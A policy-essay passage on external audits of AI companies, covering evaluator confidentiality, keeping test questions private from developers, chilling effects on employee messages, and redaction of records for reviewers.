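AI companies worry that evaluators could take secrets to their rivals. Apollo Research acknowledges that records of the later stages of training are among the companies' most valuable secrets. An evaluator who works with several companies can compare their habits, but could also carry one company's methods to another. To address this risk during the summer trial, OpenAI had staff accompany the two researchers and gave the researchers devices that never left the building. Its November agreements also require people to wait before changing jobs.

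Every extra person with access to a model's code is someone a thief could trick or bribe. Brundage and colleagues suggest that a company could show its most sensitive material to only a few members of an audit team, on its own premises and under a strict confidentiality agreement. They also suggest that an AI system could summarise records that are too sensitive to share. A summary might be enough for an auditor who wants to know how much computing power a company used. It would be riskier for an auditor looking for bias, who needs to see what other people thought unimportant. NASA's headquarters, for example, received a page about the O-rings that didn't mention the effect of temperature.

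Evaluators also need to keep some information private. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, point out that a test loses its value if the developer learns the questions in advance. The same applies when a reviewer looks for one-sided checking. If the company knows which twenty tests she will examine, its staff can take special care over them, so she should choose them herself after the work is finished.

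Employees may also write less frankly if they know that outsiders will read their messages. An engineer who would have written "I'm not sure that success was luck" to a colleague may say it aloud instead, or keep it to herself. The reviewer would then learn less from each message, and the engineer's colleagues would lose a warning. No one seems to have measured this effect at an AI company. It may be small at OpenAI, where staff already know that a court could order the company to hand over messages in California's lawsuit.

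A company could reduce the problem by letting reviewers search only for messages about a particular decision, after that decision is final, and by forbidding reviewers to name the people who wrote the messages. Messages from before the arrangement began would be especially valuable, because the people who wrote them had no reason to write for an outside reader. Those people also never agreed to let an outsider read their messages, so the company would need to remove private matters before the reviewer saw anything. If the managers whose decision was under review chose what to remove, they could also remove doubts people had expressed about the decision.
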